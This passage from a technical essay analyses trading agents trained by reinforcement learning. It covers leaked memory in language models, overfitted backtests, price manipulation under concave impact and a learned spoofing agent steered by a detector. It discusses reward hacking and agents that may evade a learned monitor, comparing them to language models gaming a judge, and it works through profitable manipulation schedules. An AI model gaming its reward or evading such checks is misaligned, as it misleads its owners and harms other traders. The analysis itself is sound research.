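Suppose that, given the data, the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1, which gives a 73% chance of buying. From memory alone, it scores "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 0. If α is 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the model is equally likely to buy or sell.

The method raises α when the model is unusually confident about a stock on a particular date. Equal confidence on all dates suggests only a favourable assessment of the company, so α stays low. Li, Wang and Ma tested five small models on five large companies. The correction cut one model's average return for 2010–2020 by 67%, the largest effect of the five. For the three larger models, the average Sharpe ratio in 2025, after their training data ended, stayed within 0.10 of its original value. This is roughly what one would expect if the method removed memory without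 otherwise changing how the model assesses stocks.

A developer could avoid the problem by testing only on dates after the model's training data end, but this period is usually too short for reliable statistics. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a more expensive solution in which a separate model is trained from scratch for each cutoff year, on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each time. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests where an existing model's knowledge ends by asking it about financial facts from each month and looking for the point where its accuracy falls.

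### A hedging agent that speculates

The market has only one recorded history, so developers who need more data write simulators that generate new prices with similar statistics. They often do this for hedging, which means holding one position to offset the risk of another. For example, a bank that has sold options can trade the underlying shares so that gains on the shares cancel losses on the options.

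Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging*, studied agents that learn to hedge by maximising the bank's risk-adjusted final gain. They found that an agent trained on realistic simulated prices also speculates on drift, the average rate at which prices rise or fall. American shares had risen over the previous ten years, so an agent trained on a simulator fitted to that period would learn to own shares and sell put options, regardless of what the bank needed to hedge.

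A simplified case makes the mechanism clear. Suppose the bank has a contract that costs it 50 dollars for every dollar a share rises and pays it 50 dollars for every dollar the share falls. Holding 50 shares removes the risk completely. If the agent holds a shares and the price changes by D, the bank's total gain is (a − 50)D. Let m be the average of D, v its variance and λ the bank's aversion to risk. If the agent maximises the average gain minus λ/2 times the variance of the gain, its objective is

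(a − 50)m − (λ/2)(a − 50)²v

This is highest when

a = 50 + m/(λv)

The agent holds 70 shares when the average price rise is 0.50 dollars, the standard deviation is 5 dollars and λ is 0.001. Fifty of these are the hedge, and the other 20 are a bet that the price will rise. An agent with nothing to hedge would buy the same 20 shares. Buehler and colleagues show that the best strategy splits into a hedge and a bet in this way for any portfolio of options if trading is free and the bank has exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion.

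After allowing for risk, the 20 extra shares are worth 5 dollars to the bank if the drift is real and cost it 5 dollars if the true drift is zero. In the second case, they also turn a position with no risk into one with a standard deviation of 100 dollars.

Drift is also very hard to estimate. For an index with a volatility of 15%, an estimate of the average annual return from ten years of data has a typical error of nearly 5 percentage points. A volatility estimate from daily prices over the same ten years has a typical error of only about 0.2 points.

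Buehler and colleagues remove the drift by reweighting the simulated paths. They first train an agent with nothing to hedge, so that it trades only to speculate. They then give each path a weight proportional to e^(−λG), where G is this agent's gain on that path, so paths on which speculation was more profitable count for less.

Suppose a simulated share is equally likely to rise by 6 dollars or fall by 4, so its drift, or average change, is 1 dollar. The speculating agent buys shares, and the resulting weights are 40% for the rise and 60% for the fall, which makes the drift 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. The prices on each path stay the same, but a hedging agent trained on the weighted paths has no drift to exploit. When trading costs money, the method only needs to make the drift too small to be worth trading on. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Deep Hedging* (2021), compares this approach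 to fund managers' risk models, which describe how shares move together without predicting which will rise.

Buehler and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 simulated paths fitted to the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large European companies. After reweighting, the average profit from holding the options was no larger than the trading cost. A new speculating agent made almost nothing, although its trading costs were also twice as high.

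They then used a second simulator to compare a hedging agent trained on the original paths with one trained on the weighted paths. When they slightly changed the probabilities of the paths, the first agent's results became much worse, while the second agent's hardly changed. They chose changes that would hurt an agent relying on drift, so the experiment shows how much worse such an agent's results can get, but not how often this would happen in a real market.

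### The best of many worthless strategies

A developer who tests many agents on a replay will find some that look good by luck, even if the replay is fair and leaks nothing. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its annual ratio measured over one year varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of 1,000 such strategies will therefore often have a measured ratio above 3, which would be extraordinary for a single strategy tested alone.

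Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximate formula for the expected best Sharpe ratio among N independent worthless strategies tested on y years of data:

expected best ≈ [0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))] / √y

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, and e is about 2.718. The number 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and 0.423 is 1 minus that constant. For 1,000 strategies and one year, the formula gives

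0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38 ≈ 3.3

More data reduces the effect of luck, but slowly.

| Worthless strategies tested | Expected best, 1 year | Expected best, 5 years | Expected best, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Bailey and colleagues showed how easily this happens by generating 1,000 days of random prices and searching through 8,800 monthly trading rules. The rules differed in the day they entered the market, how long they held, when they cut losses and whether they bought or sold short. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1% chance that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

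The formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules. But these rules amounted to many fewer than 8,800 independent trials, because buying on the 11th trading day of each month gives much the same result as buying on the 12th.

A developer using reinforcement learning runs another trial with each new random seed, reward weight or set of inputs. Sadighian's comparison of seven rewards involved 168 training runs, so the only run that beat holding Bitcoin may have done so by luck.

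On purely random prices, the strategy with the best backtest should break even afterwards, before costs. It can do worse if prices tend to return to an earlier level, because a strategy that gained as prices moved away may lose as they return. Bailey and colleagues conclude that when advisers don't control for this kind of selection, a good backtest can predict poor results.

### Correcting for the search

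Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a test that allows for the number of trials. Let S be the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, T the number of periods, and S₀ the best ratio one would expect from luck. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is

DSR = Z[ (S − S₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4) ]

Z converts the result into a probability, g₃ is the skewness of the returns, and g₄ is their kurtosis, which is high when extreme returns are common. S₀ is the part of the previous formula in square brackets, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials. Researchers commonly require a DSR of at least 0.95.

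Suppose an agent has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over 252 trading days, or 0.126 a day, and its returns are normally distributed. If the developer tested only this agent, S₀ is zero and the DSR is 0.98. If the agent was the best of 1,000, and the others' ratios varied as much as luck alone would make them, S₀ is about 0.205 a day and the DSR falls to about 0.10, so the same record is no longer convincing.

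The skewness term lowers the DSR of a strategy with occasional large losses, but only if those losses are already in the record.

Deciding how many trials to count also requires judgement. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials but had only 139 days of test data, so its threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualised. None of its strategies came close. By contrast, *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped its 2,304 trials by similarity and counted only 9 as independent. Its strategy still failed, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 against a threshold of 0.11 and a DSR of 0.40.

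Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, instead test whether choosing the best past performer helps at all. They divide the returns of all the tested strategies into blocks of time, typically 16. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 blocks, they find the strategy that did best in those eight and check how it ranked in the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the proportion of these choices for which that strategy ranked in the bottom half in the other eight blocks.

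If every strategy is worthless, the PBO should be about 50%. In one of the paper's examples, every winner had a positive Sharpe ratio in the blocks used to choose it, but 78% had a negative ratio in the other blocks. The PBO was 74%, so choosing a strategy at random would have been better. The usual alternative is to set aside one stretch of data for a final test. Bailey and colleagues object that this ignores how many strategies the developer tried, and that the developer often already knows how the market behaved in the test period.

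The DSR and the PBO can give conflicting results. Gencay had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, propose 100 strategies. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. Its DSR was 0.86, below the required 0.95, but its PBO was only 1%. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks. The PBO compares a strategy only with its competitors, which may all be bad. Here it was low because most of the other strategies lost money and the winner continued to do better than they did.

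Neither measure catches a leak of future information. Gencay's planted strategy passed both tests, with a DSR of 1.00.

### Reward hacking or overfitting?

Overfitting looks like reward hacking because the agent scores well without helping its owner. The two differ in expected reward, which Skalse and colleagues use to define hackability. The best of 1,000 worthless strategies scores well through luck in one sample, with no increase in its expected reward. An agent that exploits a simulator that fills unlimited orders at the last price has a higher expected reward, so it will keep scoring well on more data from that simulator.

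This distinction is less clear when an agent trains repeatedly on one price history. If the three-day example from the opening section always has prices of 100, 104 and 103, the agent can memorise that it should buy on day 1. Real states are so detailed that almost every moment in a price history is unique, so a large enough agent could memorise when to buy and sell throughout. Memorising is the best policy within that replay, but it still makes sense to call it overfitting, because the developer meant the recorded prices as a sample of how markets behave.

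A developer can distinguish the two by rerunning the agent on the same prices with the suspected flaw corrected, and separately running it on new prices with the flaw still there.

| Source of the gain | Same prices, flaw corrected | New prices, flaw still there | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited orders at the last price | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Reward hacking |
| Learning to use leaked future prices | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Reward hacking |
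| A hedging agent betting on false drift | Gain disappears | Gain remains on new simulated paths | Reward hacking |
| Choosing the best of 1,000 worthless strategies | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Overfitting |

The hedging agent is a special case because the drift could be real. If it is, the agent's bet on it is reward hacking only if the bank wanted the agent just to hedge, not to speculate as well.

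Language models that remember the test period are harder to classify. Suppressing one model's memory cut its returns by 67% on the same dates, which points to a leak rather than a lucky choice of strategy. If a developer only asks an existing model to trade, the test is contaminated, but the model has not hacked a reward, because nobody rewarded it for remembering. Remembering is rewarded if the developer trains or selects models by their profits in years the models have already read about, because those that remember most will tend to earn the most.

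The two changes are a limited test because a developer can correct only the flaws that someone has thought of, and new prices arrive slowly. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data before its results are clearly distinguishable from luck. A few bad months therefore do not prove overfitting, especially since the market may have changed. A profit does not prove skill either, since a portfolio with random holdings gained 23% over nine years in one of Gencay's tests. An agent can also keep its gains after both changes while exploiting a badly chosen reward, as an option seller trained on the Sharpe ratio might.

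It is best to correct the environment before trading with real money. Live trading brings new prices and removes the simulator's errors at the same time, so developers cannot tell from a loss whether the earlier profits came from the old prices or from those errors. In live trading, the agent can also move the price with its own orders, which it cannot do in a replay.

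## When the agent's own trades move the price

For an agent to learn how its own trades move prices before it trades with real money, the developer has to build market impact into the simulator. This changes the MDP's transition probabilities, because the next price now depends on the agent's order as well as on chance.

Impact has two parts. Permanent impact stays in the price and so affects every later trade, while temporary impact affects only the order that caused it. The Almgren–Chriss model, which most practitioners use, treats the two separately. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo use a version of it in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* If the agent trades v units at step t (a negative number for a sale), then

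new market price = S + θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ + σξ

price the agent pays or receives = S + κv

Here S is the market price before the trade, σ is the volatility and ξ is a random number that averages zero. θ sets the size of permanent impact and κ the size of temporary impact. The exponent δ determines how permanent impact grows with order size. Doubling an order doubles its permanent impact if δ is 1 (linear impact), but less than doubles it if δ is below 1 (concave impact). At the paper's value of δ, 0.1, doubling an order increases its permanent impact by only 7%.

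### Profiting from impact alone

*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) defines a round trip as a sequence of trades that leaves the trader with the same holdings as at the start. A price manipulation is a round trip with a positive expected profit after costs. In the paper's model, news and other people's orders move the price by zero on average, so a trader with no forecast can expect to profit only from the effect of their own trades on the price. The definition does not mention intent or deception, so it is not a test of whether a trade is illegal. It also excludes spoofing, which relies on orders that are never filled.

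Huberman and Stanzl proved that if permanent impact follows the same rule at all times, only a linear rule prevents manipulation. If buying a share raised the price by 2 cents and selling one lowered it by 1 cent, a trader could buy one share in each of m periods and then sell one in each of the next m. The gain would grow with the square of m and the costs only in proportion to m, so a long enough round trip would make money. Buying and selling must therefore have equal and opposite effects.

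Now suppose they do, but small orders move the price more per share than large ones, as happens when impact is concave. The trader can then profit by buying in small orders and selling in large ones. If large orders move the price more per share, the trader can do the reverse. Only linear impact removes both opportunities.

With enough trading periods, these profits grow without limit. Their standard deviation grows more slowly than their average, so the Sharpe ratio also grows without limit. Huberman and Stanzl call this a quasi-arbitrage. An agent rewarded with the Sharpe ratio would have as much reason to manipulate the price as one rewarded with profit.

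### Slow buying and fast selling

The experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues has 21 steps, with δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. They first work out the best round trip that uses only two trading speeds. If the agent buys α units in each of the first n steps and sells everything in equal parts over the remaining 21 − n, its expected profit is

A × α^(1+δ) − B × α²

A = (nθ/2) × [(n + 1) − (20 − n) × (n/(21 − n))^δ]

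B = κ × [n + n²/(21 − n)]

The first term is the gain from permanent impact and the second is the cost of temporary impact. Buying for 18 steps is best. A is then 0.01495, B is 0.0378 and the best α is 0.1836. The agent buys 0.1836 units in each of 18 steps and sells 1.1016 units in each of the last three.

The table compares this schedule with the same trades under linear impact. All figures are in units of 0.0001, and prices are relative to the starting price.

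| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in price from each purchase | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Fall in price from each sale | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Market price after 18 purchases | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| Average price paid | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| Average price received | 10.9 | −1.1 |
| Market price at the end | 12.2 | 0 |
| Expected profit on 3.3 units | +10.4 | −10.6 |

Each sale is six times as large as each purchase, but under concave impact it moves the price only 1.2 times as far. The 18 purchases therefore raise the price much more than the three sales lower it. As a result, the agent sells at a higher average price than it paid and earns about 0.0010. That money comes from whoever bought at prices the agent had pushed up.

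Under linear impact, the sales undo the whole rise, and the agent loses about 0.0011. No other schedule would help, because the expected profit of every round trip is then

−(κ − θ/2) × (sum of the squared trades)

This is negative whenever the agent trades, because κ is larger than θ/2. Huberman and Stanzl prove more generally that linear permanent impact rules out manipulation if a trade's immediate effect on its own price is at least half its permanent effect.

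Raising the temporary cost κ does not remove the opportunity under concave impact. Halving every trade cuts the gain by 53% but the cost by 75%, so a small enough version of the schedule always makes money. A fixed charge per unit traded, such as half the bid–ask spread, works better because it does not shrink faster than the gain as trades get smaller. A charge of 0.00026 per unit would make the 18-and-3 schedule unprofitable at any size.

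### Which impact models allow manipulation

The mathematician Jim Gatheral extended this theory to continuous trading and to impact that fades. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (Guéant, 2013) restates his basic theorem, which covers permanent impact that depends on the speed of trading. No round trip is profitable on average if the dependence is linear, but a profitable one exists if it is nonlinear and there is no temporary cost.

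Yet measured impact is concave. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (Donier, Bonart and colleagues, 2014) cites studies of shares, futures, options and Bitcoin in which the price impact of a large order, traded in pieces, grew roughly with the square root of its size. Afterwards the price moved at least part of the way back. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) estimates an exponent of 0.48 from about 190,000 large futures orders from 2012 to 2022, with impact fading over about a fifth of a day.

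So either anyone who understands impact can make profitable round trips in real markets, or the models apply the concave rule in the wrong place. If impact fades, manipulation can become less profitable, because a trader gains little from early purchases whose effect has gone by the time of the sale. Gatheral showed that if impact fades as t^(−γ), then δ + γ must be at least 1 to rule out one simple type of manipulation. Square-root impact (δ = 0.5) with γ = 0.5 just meets this condition. But *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) showed that a model can meet Gatheral's conditions and still allow manipulation.

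*Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (Lee, 2026) shows that if a simulator applies the power law to each trade and then lets the result fade as t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, manipulation is possible for every power-law exponent except 1. If the simulator instead adds up past trades first, giving older ones less weight, and then applies the power law to the total, no strategy can profit from its own impact. The paper also shows that in the first kind of model, with concave impact and no limit on trading speed, neither a spread nor a temporary cost like κv is enough by itself to rule out manipulation, but the two together can be.

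Guéant's model is the simplest illustration of why the order of the two operations matters. The price depends on the total amount the trader has bought so far, and each further share raises the price by less than the one before. When the trader sells, the price goes back down the same curve, whether the sales are large or small. Under this model, with the same exponent and coefficients, the 18-and-3 schedule loses about 0.0012.

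A developer can therefore model realistic price impact without letting the agent profit from manipulating the price. The model that Hey and colleagues fitted to their futures orders adds up trades and then applies the power law, so by Lee's theorem it rules out price manipulation. Donier and colleagues derived square-root impact from a model of the order book and proved that this model also allows no profitable round trip.

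The market in the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues is much easier to manipulate. It applies the power law to each trade, and the impact never fades. They matched θ and κ, relative to the highest of their three volatilities, to estimates from real orders, but their exponent δ of 0.1 is far below the usual measurements. If δ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the best two-speed schedule would earn about 0.00006, roughly a nineteenth of what it earns at 0.1.

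### What the learning agent earned

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether an agent could find a profitable round trip without being given a model of price impact. They used deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method for actions that can take any value in a range. At each step the agent observed its holdings, the step number and the price, and could buy or sell up to 15 units. It trained for 500 episodes and had to close its position at the last step of each one.

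The competing method used the correct form of the impact model but estimated θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, then used a numerical optimiser to find the best schedule for those estimates. The researchers tested every method on 1,000 new price paths at each of three volatilities, the highest based on Microsoft shares. The table gives average profit in units of 0.0001.

| Method | σ = 0.0168 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.002 |
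|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed schedule, true parameters | 32 (p = 0.48) | 14 (p = 0.07) | 13 (p = 0.01) |
| Optimised schedule, true parameters | 48 (p = 0.58) | 25 (p = 0.11) | 23 (p = 0.02) |
| Model fitted to 500 orders | −5,942 (46%) | −2,562 (34%) | −1,071 (54%) |
| Model fitted to 5,000 orders | −4,082 (33%) | 1 (5%) | 13 (36%) |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 (p = 0.40) | 5 (p = 0.01) | 5 (p = 0.001) |

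The researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times for the fitted models. The percentages are the share of repetitions in which the average profit differed significantly from zero.

At the middle volatility, the agent made a small but significant profit and did better than a model fitted to ten times as much data. The model fitted to 500 orders lost heavily at all three volatilities, probably because it sometimes underestimated trading costs and so traded far too much. At the lowest volatility, the model fitted to 5,000 orders outperformed the agent.

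No method was significantly profitable at the highest volatility. The opportunity was still there, because expected profit does not depend on σ. The two-speed schedule has an expected profit of 10.4 in all three columns, and the figures of 32, 14 and 13 differ from it by chance. The agent's profits at the highest volatility had a standard deviation of 434, so detecting an average of 5 would take about 30,000 test runs instead of 1,000. In practice, high volatility still protects a market, because a trader also needs a lot of data to find such a strategy or to know that it works.

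### Did the agent discover the manipulation?

The reward formula in the paper casts doubt on what the agent learned. The reward for each step is

S × v − κv²

But a purchase costs money, so the cash flow is −S × v − κv². The price term in the reward has the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward by buying and loses it by selling.

Under this reward, the agent learned to buy for 20 steps, and the closing rule then made it sell everything at the last step. When the researchers changed the sign to match the cash flow, the agent sold for 20 steps and bought everything back at the end. They attribute the direction of trading to the immediate reward, since S × v − κv² is highest at a positive value, v = S/(2κ).

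If this is right, the agent was not responding to the shape of impact. Summed over a whole episode without discounting, the printed reward is −0.0036 for the profitable 18-and-3 schedule and zero for not trading, so an agent that maximised this total would have no reason to follow the schedule.

Discounting could also explain the one-directional trading. With the paper's γ of 0.99, a reward at step 21 counts 82% as much as one at step 1. Under the printed reward, buying one unit at the start and selling it at the end therefore scores about 0.18 times the price, even if the price never moves. With the sign corrected, selling first and buying back at the end scores the same. Either way, the agent gains by making the rewarded trade early and delaying the opposite trade until the end. If the price is about 1, as the volatility figures suggest, this gain is hundreds of times larger than the agent's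 profit from manipulation.

The closing rule then turns a steady build-up into price manipulation. When impact is concave, making twenty small purchases and then one large sale is profitable, and so is the reverse. The best schedule of this type buys 0.07 units a step and earns 0.00051, very close to the agent's 0.0005. The agent could have roughly doubled its profit by starting to sell at step 19.

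The agent does appear to have kept its trades small enough to be profitable. Buying the same amount for 20 steps and then selling everything makes a profit only if each purchase is below about 0.14 units. Buying one unit a step would lose 0.105. The standard deviations in the results suggest that the agent bought only about 0.05 units a step, although it could have bought 15. Neither the immediate reward nor discounting explains why its trades were so small. At a price of 1, the formula S/(2κ) gives a purchase of 1,667 units, so an agent following it would buy the maximum of 15. The code may have used a different reward from the printed one, or something else in training may have kept the trades small.

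The final policy is a price manipulation by Huberman and Stanzl's definition, but the experiment is weak evidence that the agent discovered why it works. A simple check would be to train the same agent with linear impact, where every round trip loses money. An agent that had learned to exploit impact should then stop trading. If it still built up a position and closed it at the end, the reward and the closing rule would be the more likely cause of its trading.

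A second experiment gives better evidence that rewarding profit can lead to manipulation. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated one large institution among 20,000 small traders who tend to follow recent price moves. They trained the institution's neural network with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to the network and keeps those that score well. In a typical cycle of about 222 days, the institution bought shares, then bought and sold simultaneously to push the price up, and then gradually sold its holdings.

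In one version, the only reward was the portfolio's final return. The institution still completed 6 to 11 cycles in 2,000 days and made a realised profit of about 51%, so the gain did not depend on valuing unsold shares at an inflated price. A closing rule at the end of the episode could not have produced repeated cycles. The simulator made manipulation easier by assuming that simultaneous buying and selling raises the price, but with that effect switched off, the trained institution continued its cycles and earned slightly more.

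The claim in the title is less well supported. When Zhou and colleagues tested linear impact in a simplified set of equations, the sustained cycles disappeared. But an institution trained under linear impact might still find something to exploit, because under square-root impact Zhou and colleagues found profitable strategies even for an institution too small to sustain the cycles in those equations.

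### The reward or the market model

Whether the reward or the market model is at fault depends on whether the same round trip would make money in a real market.

If it would not, the market model is wrong. Rewarding profit was reasonable, but the simulator let the agent profit in a way that the real market does not, so this is reward hacking through a flawed environment. The owner could also lose money when the agent starts trading. Hey and colleagues found that traders who overestimate how concave impact is trade too aggressively, and can lose money even when their price forecasts are accurate. Traders who assume linear impact overestimate the cost of large orders and so trade too little, but they rarely turn a winning strategy into a losing one. A developer who is unsure of the right impact model should therefore prefer a linear one. It fits the data worse, but its errors cost less and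 it rules out manipulation.

If the round trip would also make money in a real market, the simulator should include it. The fault then lies in the reward, if the owner objects to manipulation. Making every round trip unprofitable in the simulator would stop the agent from learning the strategy there, but it would also make the simulator less accurate. An agent that kept learning from live trades could still discover the strategy, so the owner would have to exclude the behaviour directly.

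A no-manipulation condition also covers only complete round trips, so it does not rule out the closing-price trade when the reward is marked profit. In the linear market with θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, every round trip loses money, but an agent that holds 100 units can still raise its reward by buying one more. The purchase raises the price by 0.0001, so the 100 units gain 0.01 in marked value. The new unit loses 0.0002, so the reward rises by 0.0098.

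Requiring the agent to close its position removes that gain, because selling pushes the price back down. But if the simulator applies a concave price-impact rule to each trade, the same requirement can turn a steady build-up of the position into profitable manipulation. A developer therefore needs both the closing requirement and an impact model that allows no profitable round trips.

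## Spoofing and collusion learned from profit alone

Neither of those safeguards stops spoofing, in which a trader creates a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Spoof orders move the price without being executed, so rules about closing positions or the impact of completed trades don't affect them. An agent can learn to spoof only in a market where other traders react to the order book. Several researchers have simulated such markets and rewarded agents for little except profit.

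### An agent that learned to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulates a stock exchange with 1,010 background traders. Five hundred place random bids and offers around a private valuation. Another 500 buy when the price is below their own valuation and sell when it is above. The last ten are fast traders who read the order book and predict a rise when buy orders outweigh sell orders, so fake bids can mislead them.

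Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It buys shares, places bids just below the best bid, and waits for other traders to push the price up in response to the apparent demand. It then sells its shares and cancels the bids.

A learning agent later replaced this program. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate, Q, of the long-run reward from each action in each state. The state consisted of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent held shares and whether it had unfilled orders. The agent could choose from six actions.

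| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Buy now | Buys a set quantity at whatever price is available |
| Bid | Offers to buy slightly below the current price |
| Refresh bid | Cancels open orders and bids again near the current price |
| Cancel | Cancels all open orders |
| Sell | Sells all the shares it holds |
| Do nothing | |

Each of these actions is ordinary for a trader. The reward was the realised profit on each closed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. A restricted version of the agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It could not spoof because it could not place waiting bids or cancel orders.

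To measure spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to detect it. He recorded every trader's orders in the simulation and cut them into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3% of which came from the handwritten spoofer. The network gives each sequence a score from 0 to 1. The final version misclassified 37 of about 520,000 test sequences. For each action, it uses only whether the trader placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. Byrd left out prices and quantities because adding them did not improve accuracy.

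| Trader | Average daily profit (dollars) | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten honest policy | 517 | 0.000 |
| Learning agent that cannot bid or cancel | 405 | 0.000 |
| Handwritten spoofing policy | 48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning agent with all six actions | 61,764 | 0.755 |
| The same, with the detector in its reward | 19,987 | 0.072 |
| The same, with the detector in its choice of actions | 21,871 | 0.043 |

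The unconstrained agent in the fourth row learned to spoof from profit alone. Byrd supplied the actions, the size of each bid and the fast traders who react to bids, and the agent learned the order in which to take the actions. The profit in the table is for bids of 2,500 shares. With bids of 1,500 shares, the agent earned $120,997 a day. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects came from fake bids that another trader accepted.

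### Putting the detector into the reward

Byrd then used the detector to steer the agent in two ways. One changes the reward. If Θ is the detector's score for the latest 20 actions and r is the reward for closing a profitable position, the agent receives

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A score of 0 leaves the reward unchanged and a score of 1 removes it. This adjustment is meant to change which policy is best, unlike the potential-based shaping described earlier.

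The multiplication makes the penalty weak when spoofing is very profitable. Suppose an honest trade earns 500 dollars and a spoofed one earns 60,000. At a score of 0.95, the spoofed trade still brings a reward of 3,000. The honest trade brings a higher reward only if the spoofed trade's score is above about 0.992.

The other method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Byrd's agent normally picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to e^Q(s,a), so actions with higher estimates are more likely. Reranking adds each candidate action to the agent's recent history, scores the resulting sequence, and uses

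P(a | s) = e^(Q(s,a) × (1 − Θ_a)) / sum over all actions j of e^(Q(s,j) × (1 − Θ_j))

Suppose the agent's estimate is 3 for bidding and 1 for doing nothing. Without the detector, it bids 88% of the time. If the bid would bring the score to 0.9, the bid's exponent falls from 3 to 0.3, and the agent bids 33% of the time.

This formula never forbids an action, because even a score of 1 only sets the exponent to zero. It can also make an action more likely when the detector flags it. If the bid has an estimate of −2 and doing nothing has an estimate of 0, the agent bids 12% of the time without the detector. A score of 0.9 changes the bid's exponent from −2 to −0.2, and the agent then bids 45% of the time. Subtracting a penalty from Q would avoid this.

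Both methods also break the Markov assumption, because the score depends on the last 20 actions and the agent's state doesn't record them.

### Did the guided agents stop spoofing?

Byrd concludes that the guided agents make high profits without learning to spoof, but the paper defines spoofing as a high detector score. The guidance worked by that definition, because it cut the average score by at least 90%. However, the guided agents still earned about forty times as much as the honest policy, and the source of that profit matters.

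Byrd's profit figures are averages per trader. Total profit across the whole market is almost zero, so some traders' gains come from other traders' losses.

| Trader in the market | Combined daily loss of the ten fast traders (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Handwritten honest policy | 13,000 |
| Unconstrained learning agent | 7,024,000 |
| Guided by reward | 786,000 |
| Guided by reranking | 768,000 |

The guidance prevented almost 90% of the damage, but the fast traders still lost about sixty times as much as they did with an honest trader in the market. The guided agents kept only about 3% of the money they lost, and the rest went to the 1,000 slower traders. Acting on the order book is what distinguishes the fast traders, so the agents' waiting bids are the most likely cause of their losses.

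Much of the reranked agent's profit seems to have come from behaviour that the detector scores as innocent, rather than from less frequent spoofing. Its score was about 6% of the unconstrained agent's, but it earned 21,871 dollars, while 6% of the unconstrained agent's profit is about 3,500 dollars, or 6,900 at that agent's most profitable bid size. The comparison is crude, because profit need not rise in proportion to the score.

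Some of that behaviour may be innocent. Neither honest trader in the table places waiting bids, so they are a poor standard for judging an agent that does. A patient buyer who genuinely wants the shares might also earn more than 517 dollars, and might mislead the fast traders without meaning to.

The agents may instead have found a form of spoofing that the detector misses. The detector learned from a single handwritten spoofer and has no information about order size, so it cannot distinguish a bid for 2,500 shares from a bid for 10. An agent could spoof by keeping one large bid in place, without repeatedly cancelling and rebidding as the handwritten program does. Byrd cites a 2020 study in which Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofing agent against a detector, and the agent learned to disguise its orders as market making.

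Researchers could settle much of this by examining the agents' own order records. Byrd's agent is allowed to hold only a fixed number of shares, so a bid it places while already holding that many is hard to explain as honest buying, and researchers could count those bids. They could also rerun the market with the agent's unfilled bids hidden from the other traders and measure how much of the profit remains.

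The experiment shows that guidance made the agents less harmful, but not whether they stopped spoofing. Profit multiplied by (1 − Θ) is a new proxy reward that combines an outcome reward with a learned one. An agent can raise it by behaving honestly, but also by spoofing in ways that the detector scores lower. Language models trained against a judge can similarly improve their scores without improving their behaviour. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

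### Manipulation as a given action, and as a sequence

Other experiments are often cited as evidence that agents learn to manipulate markets, but they differ in how much of the manipulation the researchers supplied.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models trading as an MDP on a small grid. Each cell represents a mix of two contracts, and an obstacle represents a lack of willing sellers. The agent can buy and sell honestly or use actions labelled as manipulative, which move the obstacle. From one cell, it can reach the target portfolio in two manipulative steps, while the honest route takes four. The researchers calculated the best policy directly, and it included manipulation in most states. They say they chose this grid partly because manipulation might not be optimal in others.

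The model is more useful for comparing deterrents. Raising the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, as a fine would, removed manipulation from the best policy because the agent's reward included that cost. Making manipulation less reliable did not remove it, even when it worked only 10% of the time.

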